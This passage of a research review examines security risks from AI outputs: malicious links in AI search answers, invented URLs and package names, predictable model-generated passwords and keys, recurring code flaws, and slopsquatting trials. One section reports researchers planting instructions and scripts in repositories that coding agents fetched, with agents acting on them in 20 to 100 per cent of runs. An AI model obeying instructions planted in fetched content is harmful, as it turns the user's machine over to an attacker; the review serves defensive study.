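By 2026, Netcraft regarded this as the more pressing danger. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, natural questions about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. About 1.7 per cent of the answers, or roughly 50, contained a malicious link, and 0.28 per cent of all the links were malicious. Perplexity returned the most. In one Copilot answer, the first link was again a fake Wells Fargo login page, this time on its own domain.

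These links led to live sites under attackers' control, whereas the 2025 test mostly found unclaimed or inactive domains. Netcraft expects attackers to put more effort into getting their pages into AI search results than into registering domains that models invent. That may well be right, but the two tests can't show how much less often models now invent domains. They used different products and counted different things, and the newer one gives a figure only for malicious links, not for unregistered domains. It also covered only very large brands, while the older one found the worst results among small brands.

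AI search tools do not seem much more likely than ordinary search engines to cite malicious domains. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries, mostly on trending topics, through six AI search tools as well as Google and Bing. They counted a domain as malicious if at least two security vendors had flagged it. Between 0.23 and 0.34 per cent of the domains that the AI tools cited were malicious, compared with 0.23 per cent for Google and 0.42 per cent for Bing.

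The choice of questions can greatly change such a rate. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, judged 47 per cent of the answers from seven AI search tools to be risky. They built their queries from the addresses of 100 websites they already knew to be harmful, or from keywords on those sites' pages. Their test shows that the tools often fail to recognise a bad site when a query leads straight to it, but not how often ordinary queries lead to one.

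### Inventions that survive a search

A model with a search tool can copy real addresses from the results, but it can still write addresses that the search didn't return. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten search-enabled systems gave as sources in answers to research questions. When a link was dead, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted the address as invented if they found no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed and the link was out of date.

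By this test, the systems invented between 3 and 13 per cent of their links. Google's research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, had the highest rate, at 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's equivalent invented 3.5 per cent, so a longer process does not necessarily produce more invented links. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that those models wrote some addresses without having retrieved them.

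The archive is incomplete, so a few of the pages counted as invented may have existed. The rates also count whole addresses, so a made-up article on a real newspaper's site counts as much as a made-up domain, although only the made-up domain would interest an attacker. People asking for sources want articles and papers, so these figures can't replace the missing measurement of how often products with search invent login domains.

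Search can also fail without the user noticing. In Mashood and Nabeel's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash improved slightly when it could search, from 77 to 80 per cent correct, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 74 to 5 per cent. Its search tool had timed out for most brands, and the model filled the lists with plausible domains that didn't exist. The demand for 50 domains again caused some of the errors, but a product that normally searches may also rely on the model's memory when its search fails.

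### Scam addresses learned in training

A model can also repeat a malicious address from its training data, without inventing it or finding it through a search. This may account for many of the 13,229 flagged addresses in Unit 42's study. The post calls them hallucinated, but they pointed to sites that already existed, so the models could have memorised them. The models may have invented others that attackers had already registered. Unit 42 doesn't separate the two groups.

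Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested directly for memorised addresses. They had a model turn the text of known scam sites into ordinary-sounding programming requests, then gave these to four models without search. On average, 4.24 per cent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then gave seven newer models 1,377 requests that had led all four original models to produce malicious code. The newer models did so in 12.9 to 47.3 per cent of cases. These rates are higher because of how the requests were selected, so they are a poor guide to the average programmer's risk, but they show that newer models had learned many of the same bad addresses.

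At least one person has lost money this way. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to trade cryptocurrency. The program sent the key to the user's wallet to a fraudulent service, and the user lost about $2,500 within half an hour. The scammers had spread documentation for their service across sites that programmers trust, and Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Chen and colleagues present the loss as an example of what models absorb in training, while Luo and colleagues attribute it to ChatGPT's search function. In either case, the scammers had to plant their address where an AI product would pick it up, which takes more work than registering a domain that a model already gives out.

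## Measurements of passwords, default settings and advice

The risk with passwords and settings depends on how well an attacker can guess what a model gave someone else, because the attacker has nothing to register.

### One password in 18 of 50 answers

A proper password generator picks every character at random, with all characters equally likely, whereas a language model strongly favours some over others.

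*Vibe Password Generation*, published by the AI security company Irregular in February 2026, measured how often models repeat passwords. Irregular sent several models a one-line request for a password 50 times each, always in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 different passwords. One came up 18 times, and three others came up twice each.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed narrow patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with the same letter, and almost half of those had the same second character. Gemini 3 Pro's output included a warning against relying on its password, but the reason given was that the password had passed through servers, when the real problem was that it was easy to guess.

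Models are also predictable when making other choices that are meant to be random. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 supposedly random strings from each of several models, and every model clearly favoured some characters over others. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained to be assistants pick the number 7 too often and avoid repeating a number, as people do. Base models, which haven't had that training, were closer to random. Some of the predictability may therefore come from assistant training.

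### What a single guess is worth

Security engineers measure the strength of a password in bits. A password of n bits is as hard to guess as one choice among 2ⁿ equally likely ones. Irregular assumes a set of 70 characters, so a random character has log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits, and a random password of 16 characters has about 98 bits. Popular strength meters rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits. These meters check the kinds of characters, common formats and dictionary words, but can't detect that a model has given the same string to other people.

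Irregular instead estimated the Shannon entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p over all the passwords a model might give, where p is each password's probability. For Claude, it calculated the entropy of each character position across 50 passwords and added the results, which gave about 27 bits. For GPT-5.2, it used the probabilities that the model output while generating a 20-character password. This gave an estimate of about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random string of that length. Irregular equates 20 bits with about a million guesses, which a computer can make in seconds if nothing limits the number of attempts.

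For Claude, even 27 bits is too generous. Adding up the positions treats them as independent, although in Claude's passwords the first few characters largely determine the rest. The bigger problem is that an average is the wrong measure of what an attacker can do with one guess. The right one is min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely password:

min-entropy = −log₂ (probability of the most likely password)

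Claude's most common password had a probability of 18/50, or 0.36, which corresponds to about 1.5 bits (−log₂ 0.36). An attacker who tries that password first would therefore be right 36 per cent of the time.

| Measure of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords | Bits |
|---|---|
| Strength meters | about 100 |
| 16 random characters, for comparison | 98 |
| Irregular's estimate of Shannon entropy | 27 |
| Min-entropy | 1.5 |

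Shannon entropy is an average, so it can hide the risk from a common password. Suppose a generator gives the same password 36 per cent of the time and a perfectly random 98-bit one otherwise. Its entropy is about 64 bits because the random passwords raise the average, but an attacker who tries the common password on every account will open 36 per cent of them. Limits on failed logins don't help much, since the attacker needs only one attempt per account.

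The 36 per cent figure is rough because it comes from only 50 answers. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 50 per cent, or between about 1 and 2 bits. The figure also comes from one wording and one set-up, in which Claude ran without the standing instructions that Anthropic's own apps add. A later test by GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials in code, suggests that wording and set-up matter a lot. In its sample, passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lower-case letter, so Irregular's most common password, which begins with a capital, apparently never appeared. An attacker would therefore have to know or guess roughly how the victim had asked. Raising the temperature to the highest setting Claude allows made no clear difference.

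GitGuardian asked 40 models from 11 providers for 200 passwords each. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated itself the most, and only 35 per cent of its passwords were unique. For Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the figure was between 50 and 60 per cent, while the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. An attacker would therefore need many guesses for GPT-5 where one might be enough for Claude. GPT-5's passwords aren't necessarily strong, though, because a model can avoid exact repeats and still vary only a few characters. Llama 3.3 70B put the same run of six characters into 96 per cent of its passwords.

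### Passwords that coding agents choose

People who ask a chatbot for a password know where it came from, but coding agents also create passwords when they set up databases and other services, often without the user mentioning one.

An agent can easily generate passwords safely by running a standard random generator on the user's machine. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models produce reasonably random numbers when they use such tools, or even when they work through a generator's algorithm step by step. But agents don't always use these methods. Irregular tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and two Google agents. Claude Code usually made up the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5, and usually called a random generator when it ran on Opus 4.6. Changing one word of the request made the newer version go back to inventing passwords, and Google's command-line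 agent behaved the same way. Codex switched between the two methods.

The wording of the larger task also affected some agents. These agents tended to use a random generator when the user asked for a "secure" database server, but sometimes invented the password when the user left that word out. Irregular's post shows invented passwords and keys in several kinds of file, including database configurations and the code of a web service. The post gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

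### How many are in use

Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of model-written passwords and found dozens of matches, some of them in test code and set-up instructions. To try to count such passwords, GitGuardian trained Markov chains, which are simple statistical models of which characters tend to follow which, on its 8,000 generated passwords. On fresh passwords, the chains identified the right model 55 per cent of the time and the right provider 65 per cent.

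GitGuardian then ran the chains on 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 of them, roughly one in 1,200, as written by a model. About 1,800 files that store an application's private settings contained at least one of these passwords. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread, although it sells tools for finding such passwords and so had some reason to conclude the opposite.

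The count could be too high or too low. GitGuardian doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its final test, and a rate of one in a thousand would produce 34,000 false matches among 34 million passwords. But it also set strict thresholds and left out xAI's models, whose passwords look too much like weak human ones. Of the 8,700 code changes with a password that looked like one from Anthropic's models, only 41 named Claude as co-author, but that label is optional.

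Passwords on public GitHub have already leaked, so it hardly matters how easy they are to guess. The count is useful as a hint about how often unpublished passwords follow the same pattern. About one in 4,300 passwords in the sample matched Anthropic's pattern. If the same were true of passwords in general, and 36 per cent of those were the same string, guessing that string would work on about one in 12,000 random accounts. The odds would be much better against services that the attacker has reason to think a particular model set up, which is the case Irregular worries about.

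### Default keys, usernames and tools

Web applications also need secret keys, for example to sign the tokens that show which user has logged in. Anyone who knows the key can pose as any user, including the administrator.

For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti had a range of models write 20,656 complete applications. The researcher varied the theme, programming language, framework and temperature, but each model kept using its own small set of secret keys and default logins. One key, common to several models, appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7 per cent. If a new application had a 5.7 per cent chance of signing its tokens with that key, its signing key would have a min-entropy of at most about 4 bits. The real chance is probably lower, because the count includes any use of the string anywhere in an application.

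These keys look like placeholders that a developer should replace before launch, and anyone who read the file would probably notice them. The passwords in Irregular's test look random, so even a careful reader might accept them. Also, the applications in Invicti's test never went live, so that test can't show how many owners would have changed the keys.

Agents can also leave secrets in existing software. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which a coding agent's work passed its checks but was insecure. In ten of them, the agent had written a key, token or password directly into the code. All 170 cases were failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents do this per task.

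Usernames are a weaker case. Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that tries common usernames and weak passwords on database and file servers. The researchers asked two mainstream models for help setting up a database, and both gave nearly identical instructions with the kind of generic username that the botnet tries. The report's summary lists the mass reuse of AI-generated examples as one of two causes of the current attacks, but the evidence for this is thin. The same usernames have appeared in tutorials for years, which is presumably where the models learned them, and Check Point Research doesn't think the botnet specifically targets servers that people set up with AI. Its estimate of more than 50,000 vulnerable servers also includes servers set up without AI.

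Coding agents also tend to choose particular tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, recorded 2,430 choices by Claude Code across 20 categories of software. Amplifying's follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, tested a newer Claude model, which chose Stripe every time it named a payment service. But in 13 of the 20 categories, the most common choice changed with the project's other technology. An attacker gains little from knowing that an application uses Stripe, which is a real company with its own security staff. However, Amplifying (2026) sells this kind of measurement to toolmakers who want agents to pick their products, so querying a model to find its usual answers is already an ordinary business service.

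### Predicting an application's flaws

A model that reuses keys may also repeat other mistakes in the code it writes. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language requests. They audited 200 that were live on the internet. AI agents produced 11,150 reports of flaws, which the researchers merged and checked, partly by hand, to reach a final count of 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 91 per cent had at least one flaw. The flaws followed eight recurring patterns, and many let users see or do things that they shouldn't.

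Human programmers also repeat mistakes, but AI models may do so more. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found far more flaws in AI-written Python than in human-written Python, but almost the same number of different types, 43 to 45 from each source.

Code from different assistants also seems to share many flaws. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same three office tasks, such as sending e-mails from a list. Of the 17 types of flaw found in the scripts, nine appeared in code from all three assistants and 14 in code from at least two. The study covered only nine scripts, and its AI reviewer, Claude Code, could list at most five flaws in each. The reviewer listed five every time, so the similar totals for the three assistants partly reflect that limit.

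Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested whether an outsider could use this repetition, which the measurements above do not test. They used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 1,050 generated programs. For each model, they built a table linking features any visitor can see, such as a login form or a file upload, to the flaws that usually came with them in that model's code. They then used the table to predict flaws in new applications from the visible features alone, and compared the predictions with the results of two automatic code scanners.

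At least one prediction was right for 69 per cent of the new applications according to one scanner and 73 per cent according to the other. Random guesses of the same number of flaws per application achieved this for 10 and 20 per cent. The table's advantage over random guessing remained when the researchers removed the most common flaws, so it did not come only from predicting flaws that are found everywhere. Many of the individual predictions were still wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was the most predictable model, and 54 per cent of the flaws predicted for it were present. GPT-5.2 was next, at 36 per cent.

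Knowing the exact model helped less than the headline figures suggest. When Kordonsky and colleagues deliberately used another model's table, the share of an application's flaws that they predicted fell by 16 percentage points on average, but they still found nearly three quarters as many as with the right table. Much of the predictive power must therefore come from coding patterns that the models share, or from the features themselves, since login forms tend to have certain flaws whoever writes them. Experienced security testers already use such rules of thumb, but the main comparisons are with random guesses and wrong tables. It therefore remains unclear how far the method would beat a good tester, or whether human-written applications are harder to predict.

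The scanners' false alarms also weaken the evidence. Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 82 per cent of one scanner's findings and 74 per cent of the other's to be insecure code. Invicti's researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious alerts in the applications from Invicti's own study and found that only a handful were real. The two checks may have used different standards, because code can be insecure in principle without giving an attacker a way in. Kordonsky and colleagues also did not attack any live systems, so the hit rates are better read as the chance of knowing where to look than as the chance of breaking in.

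### Advice

There is much less evidence on ordinary advice, and it comes mainly from marketing. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports a test by the marketing-research company SparkToro and a partner. They had 600 volunteers ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI for product or brand recommendations, using 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times in all. The tools almost never gave the same list twice.

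An attacker wouldn't need to predict the whole list of products an AI model recommends. A product that appears in most of the lists is predictable even if the other items and the order keep changing, just as one common password is a risk however varied the rest are. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* notes that the share of answers in which a brand appeared was steadier than its position. Recommendations also depend on the tool. In Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, ChatGPT and Google's AI agreed on only 47 per cent of identical shopping questions.

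These tests measure how steady the recommendations are. They include no case of anyone studying a model's usual advice and then exploiting the people who followed it. They also cover only shopping, so their figures aren't useful for judging how steady advice is about investments or travel routes. A model may repeat a customer-support number far more reliably than a list of headphones, because a request for the number has one right answer. In the two real cases described earlier, the fake Wells Fargo login page and the $2,500 wallet theft, an AI tool's answer put people at risk, but both relied on content that scammers had planted.

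## Trials in which researchers claimed the invented names

Querying a model shows what it tells people, but not whether anyone acts on it. To find out, a researcher can claim a name that a model invented, put something harmless there and wait for requests. An ideal trial would count requests from real users and trace each one to a model's answer, but no published trial has done both. Two of the trials below counted real downloads but could not see who made them or why. In the third, researchers watched AI tools use invented names on the researchers' own machines, but counted no outside users.

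### An empty Python package

Lanyado ran the first trial between December 2023 and March 2024. He had asked four models thousands of how-to questions about five programming languages, and found 215 invented package names that all four gave. Outsiders could not have claimed some of the names he found. Of the questions that produced an invented name, only 2.9 per cent for Go and 21.2 per cent for .NET produced one that an attacker could use, according to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*. Go has no central registry, so its package addresses often begin with a domain or account that someone already holds. The .NET registry reserves certain prefixes for companies such as Microsoft.

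For the trial, Lanyado chose a Python package name that models kept recommending. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool, but the package that installs it has a different name. Models recommended a package named after the tool, and PyPI had no such package. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. As a control, he also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from automatic scanners.

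In three months, the empty package received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado calls authentic. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency*, quoting The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), puts the figure at more than 15,000. Neither account explains the difference.

He also searched GitHub and found several large companies that used or recommended the package. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, included a step to install the package, but they no longer do. Hugging Face referred to the package in one of its own projects and removed the reference after he pointed it out.

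The trial shows that a wrong install command can bring a lot of traffic to whoever holds the name, but not that models caused the traffic. The Register blames the AI's bad advice, but *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says the downloads could equally have come from mistaken advice on message boards or from users' own errors. Someone who knows the tool's name might well guess that the package has the same one. The control only picks up automatic traffic, so it can't distinguish people who guessed the name from people who followed a model's advice.

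The trial may also have inflated the count. Before December 2023, the wrong command produced an error, so anyone who put it in a project's instructions would probably have noticed when they tried it. Once the empty package existed, the command seemed to work, so the mistake could stay in the instructions and lead more people to the package, including people who had never asked a model anything.

In a later trial, described in *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026), a researcher at the security company Aikido, found npx commands in documentation and scripts that named packages which did not exist. Developers use npx to run JavaScript tools, and it downloads a tool from npm if the machine doesn't already have it. Eriksen claimed 14 of the missing names in July 2025 and more the following January, for a total of 128. By then, the packages had been downloaded 121,539 times. Downloads dipped over the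 Christmas holidays, which suggests that people's work accounted for many of them.

Three names received 79 per cent of the downloads. All three were the names of real tools whose packages are published under different names, as with the Hugging Face tool. Each was downloaded between about 15,600 and 48,400 times in roughly six months. Eriksen doesn't trace these names to models. A total like Lanyado's could therefore arise without a model, although a model that keeps repeating the wrong name would add to the confusion.

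### A name that spread through agents' instructions

The same search turned up a name that a model very probably did invent. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes react-codeshift, which blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name already appeared in 237 GitHub repositories when Eriksen claimed it on npm on 14 January 2026, mostly in skills, the instruction files that agents load.

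All 237 references trace back to one change to a public collection of skills. On 17 October 2025, the collection's owner added 47 model-written skills, apparently without anyone reviewing them, and at least two contained the command. About a hundred of the repositories are direct copies of that collection. One user copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

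The figure of 237 therefore reflects how widely one mistake spread, not how often models make it. Eriksen doesn't report asking any model for the name, which could be found by searching public code. This danger differs somewhat from the one in the earlier sections, where a model normally has to repeat an invented name before it is worth claiming. Here one invention was enough, because every agent that loads the file gets the same wrong command.

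The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the day it went up, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen says names nobody uses typically get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and from mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry), and none after that. The post concludes that the 12 later downloads came from AI agents following the skills.

### Whether the 12 downloads came from agents

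The evidence supports the first half of this argument fairly well. npm's *numeric precision matters*, an old explanation of the registry's statistics, defines a download count as the number of times npm has served the package file, whether to people, build servers, mirrors or robots. A mirror fetches each version once, usually on the day it appears, which would produce a burst like the one on the first day. Four of the other placeholders on Eriksen's list had fewer than 100 downloads each, so they can't have had much traffic after their own first burst. Even a few downloads a day is more than most packages get, since 87 per cent averaged no more than one a day in an old count from npm's *download-counts*.

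So someone or something probably did run the command, but it is harder to establish that it was an agent. npm notes that build servers normally keep a copy of each package they fetch, but that disposable ones, which start afresh for each job, download it again every time. One automated job could therefore account for all 12 downloads. A person could also have read the skill and typed the command, and some robots may have arrived late. The public counts do not distinguish between these cases, and an empty package has no code to report what installed it.

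It is still reasonable to guess that agents made the downloads, since the command appeared mainly in files written for them. But Durnas, who also works at Aikido, goes too far in stating as fact that agents were installing the package in real environments. A better test would have been to publish a second, equally plausible name that appeared in no skill and compare downloads of the two for a few months. Even if all 12 downloads came from agents, they could have come from one user's machine.

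### Projects too new for a model to know

Spira and colleagues ran the AI tools themselves, so they knew what had caused each request. They gave six models the names of 15 GitHub projects, without the owners' names, and asked each model for each project's address 100 times. Ten of the projects were created in 2025 and were on GitHub's trending list. The other five were created between 2013 and 2018 and were among the best known on the site.

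The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4 per cent of answers about the new projects and in 0.9 per cent of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a new project, the model never gave the right owner.

The likely reason is that a model can only recall an owner who appears in its training data. Every project that a model got right was older than its training cutoff. Models therefore get new projects wrong, but most new projects are obscure, and a wrong answer is useless to an attacker if nobody asks the question. A project that has just become popular is useful to an attacker because many people ask about it and it is missing from the models' training data. A later model may well name the owner correctly, but by then other new projects will be popular.

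In many of the wrong answers, the account named as the project's owner already belonged to someone else. Of the 6,000 answers about new projects, 27 per cent named an owner whose account name was available to register. This share ranged from 2.8 to 58 per cent depending on the project.

Much as in Churilov's study of packages, the models shared few names, but some of those names came up often. The models produced 1,616 different addresses, and only 18 of the registrable ones came from two or more models. But two of the ten new projects each had one registrable address that all six models gave, and that address made up about a third of all answers about the project. An attacker could have guessed some of the wrong owners without querying a model.

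The paper's abstract reports that models give wrong identifiers in "up to 85%" of repository requests and "up to 100%" of skill installations. These figures are for the worst cases tested, and the introduction gives a different maximum for repositories, up to 100 per cent. Neither the maxima nor the 92.4 per cent average measures how often ordinary requests go wrong, because people also ask for older projects, paste in full addresses and use tools that look things up.

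### The same requests inside coding tools

Searching the web first greatly reduces the models' errors. Spira and colleagues repeated the requests in Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, which can search the web. Four of the six models usually searched first, and their error rates on the new projects fell to between 1.5 and 8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31 per cent of runs and was wrong 71.5 per cent of the time.

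Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, rarely searched. It produced an address in only 57 per cent of runs, and 82 per cent of those addresses were wrong. In 26 per cent of all runs, it produced an address that an outsider could have registered, which is a better guide to the risk than the error rate.

Small changes in a request can also determine whether the tool searches, though no wording was safe with every model. When the researchers told Cursor CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, to fetch a project, it searched 99 per cent of the time and was wrong in 12 per cent of cases. When they asked it only to write out the command, it searched 2 per cent of the time and was wrong in 98 per cent of cases.

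Product updates can also change the error rate. In tests of one project with the same model, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI was wrong in 65 to 75 per cent of runs. The April version was wrong in 5.6 per cent when told directly to fetch the project, but it still did badly when asked for the command. Rates like these can go out of date within months. Spira and colleagues recommend that developers make their tools search before every fetch.

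### Skills with confusing names

The skill tests used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines, and ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for it. Spira and colleagues asked the assistant to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered.

The 91 per cent figure covers 14 skills that the researchers picked because their names fitted two kinds of error the assistant had made in preliminary tests, so it is not the error rate for the whole marketplace. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations. In 40 attempts with four models, the assistant never installed the right skill, and in 38 it chose the same unregistered identifier.

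These mistakes have little to do with how new the skill is, so training models on more recent data would not necessarily fix them. A ClawHub skill has a title that people see and a separate identifier that the software uses, and the assistant can drop or change words when it converts one into the other. For the popular skill, the researchers blame ClawHub's instructions to agents, which the assistant loads at every installation. When they asked six models for an installation command without those instructions, none gave the same wrong identifier, although some invented packages elsewhere. Popular skills are still the most exposed because more people ask for them.

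### Harmless demonstrations on nine tools

To test the rest of the path, Spira and colleagues registered the owner name that models most often guessed for one popular project and uploaded a harmless copy of the real project there. After a tool fetched the copy, they changed the files on their own test machine, adding either instructions for the agent or a script that posed as part of the project. They then recorded whether the tool followed the instructions or ran the script. The skill tests worked similarly. Strangers who found a public copy got the real project or skill, and the researchers deleted the copies at the end of the study.

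The ranges in the table cover different models, product versions and kinds of planted content.

| Tool | Fetched the researchers' copy | Fetched it and acted on the planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 runs | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 8–10 of 10 | 40–100% |
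| ZeroClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The path worked at least some of the time in all nine products, but there were too few trials to rank them. Seven successes in 20 trials, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent. All six coding tools were also tested on the same project, for which most models give the same wrong owner.

Some of the coding tools read the fetched files and acted on them at once, while others did so only after the user asked an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project. None of the six refused because of what the files contained. Among the personal assistants, only OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused.

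### What a real attack would still have to get past

Because the researchers added the hostile content only on their own machines, it never had to pass the checks at GitHub or ClawHub. When they reported their findings, ClawHub replied that claiming an identifier isn't enough for an attack, since it scans new skills and blocks malicious ones. Spira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They point to research on simple ways to evade such scanners, and to a study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. That study shows that some malicious skills have got through, but not how likely a given one is to get through. The same question remains open for PyPI and npm, because the packages in those two trials were empty and contained nothing for a scanner to detect.

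The damage would also depend on what the tool can reach. NanoClaw's developers replied that the planted code had stayed inside the isolated environment where their assistant runs. An attacker could still have taken any data the assistant had there, but the 100 per cent in the table doesn't mean the attacker would have controlled the whole computer.

Spira and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this method to build a botnet, and they call their results a lower bound on the real exposure because many other products probably have the same weakness. A lower bound is plausible for the range of affected products, but it doesn't apply to the error rates, because they chose projects and skills that models were likely to get wrong. They don't report how many strangers fetched their public copies, so the study gives no estimate of how many machines such a botnet would gain.

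## What registries, domain records and attack reports show

In tests, AI tools fetched what they found under invented names and sometimes ran it. Whether criminals take advantage of this is harder to establish. People who say that they do are often making three claims at once:

1. Someone registered a name that a model had invented.
2. Someone used that name to do harm.
3. The attacker found the name by probing a model.

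The first claim needs a dated record of the model's answer and a later registration of the name in it. The second needs malware or a phishing page under that name. The third is about how the attacker chose the name, which neither registries nor domain sellers record. The attacker's method matters for defence because watching for new registrations might catch an attacker who picks names without querying a model, but watching for suspicious queries won't.

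### Invented package names that later found an owner

Churilov has the clearest evidence for the first claim because the models' answers are dated. The five models answered in late April 2026. By early November, people had registered 25 (1.1 per cent) of the 2,282 names the models had invented, 22 on PyPI and 3 on npm. The quickest registration came after 13 days. For names that fewer than five models had invented, the median wait was 89 days.

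Churilov can confirm malware in only one of the 25 packages, an npm package that npm has since removed. Two others are empty, and the publisher of one describes it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22, so more of them could be malicious. PyPI also shows no creation date for deleted malware, so Churilov could not count those packages as new registrations.

The one malicious npm package is better evidence for the first two claims than any of the attack reports below. A model suggested the package's name when it was unregistered, and someone later published malware under it. But Churilov doesn't know whether the attacker had consulted a model, or whether anyone installed the package because a model suggested it.

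A registration alone is weak evidence of intent. Models invent plausible names, so a developer with a real project may want the same one. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. Aikido Security harmlessly claimed 128 npm names, and anyone who saw only the registry's records might well have taken them for an attack.

The 1.1 per cent figure also lacks a baseline. People keep registering new packages, so they will take some plausible names whether or not a model has ever produced them. If 1 per cent of comparable names that models don't invent were also registered within six months, Churilov's figure would not be evidence of slopsquatting.

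An attacker who probed several models would presumably favour the names that all of them give. But people registered 1 of the 104 names that all five models invented and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1 per cent of each group. This is weak evidence against probing, because one or two more registrations would have changed the first rate a lot, and registry rules prevent outsiders from registering many of the 104 names.

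Churilov also found that at least 23 of the suggested names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware before the models were tested. These are separate from the 2,282 invented names, because Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package held it when the model suggested it. Two more npm names with malware records belonged to packages that were no longer published.

Earlier models may also have invented the 23 names, and attackers may have noticed. But many of the names could equally be ordinary typosquats, since names that models invent are often one character away from a real one. A model might also have repeated a name from public code or from a warning about the malware.

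Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them after the malware is gone. The 13 on npm are less of a risk because the registry now holds those names. The risk from the ten on PyPI depends on whether PyPI has blocked people from registering them again.

### Invented domains that phishers registered

Unit 42 monitored web domains in a similar way. It put the roughly 250,000 unregistered domains from its study on a watchlist and compared the list with records of new registrations. When someone registered a listed domain, Unit 42 examined the registration details and the site. It removed domains that looked harmless, such as those the brand itself had bought.

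Unit 42 withholds the brands' names but describes six cases:

| Brand imitated | Form of the domain | Time from the model's answer to registration | What Unit 42 found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace of a national postal service | Similar to the marketplace's own | 23 days | Phishing kit |
| National postal delivery service | Brand + "app" | 51 days | Malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | Brand + "login" | 45 days | Copy of the site that collected logins |
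| Competing betting company | Brand + "es" | 40 days | Same design, same owner |
| Regional European bank | Brand + "empresas" (companies) | 35 days | A repeat registration, with no attack described |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Brand + "business" | Registered 11 months before the answer | Fake page that collected corporate logins |

In the first case, the two models produced 13 web addresses on the domain on 8 March 2026, and both did so at all three temperatures. On 31 March someone registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace. The copy collected card details and national identity data, and its operator could handle victims' one-time passwords by hand from a control panel.

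In the second case, the models first gave the domain on 18 February. On 10 April someone registered it and put up a page in the postal service's colours, with a made-up rating of 4.8 stars. The page offered visitors an Android app that contained malware. Unit 42 detected both registrations within a day.

The two postal cases and the two betting cases support the first claim. They also support the second, because the sites were built to deceive people. But Unit 42 doesn't report how many people the sites deceived or how those people reached them. Phishers usually send people to fake postal sites by text message or e-mail, and a site that works this way does harm without a model being involved.

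### Whether the phishers had asked a model

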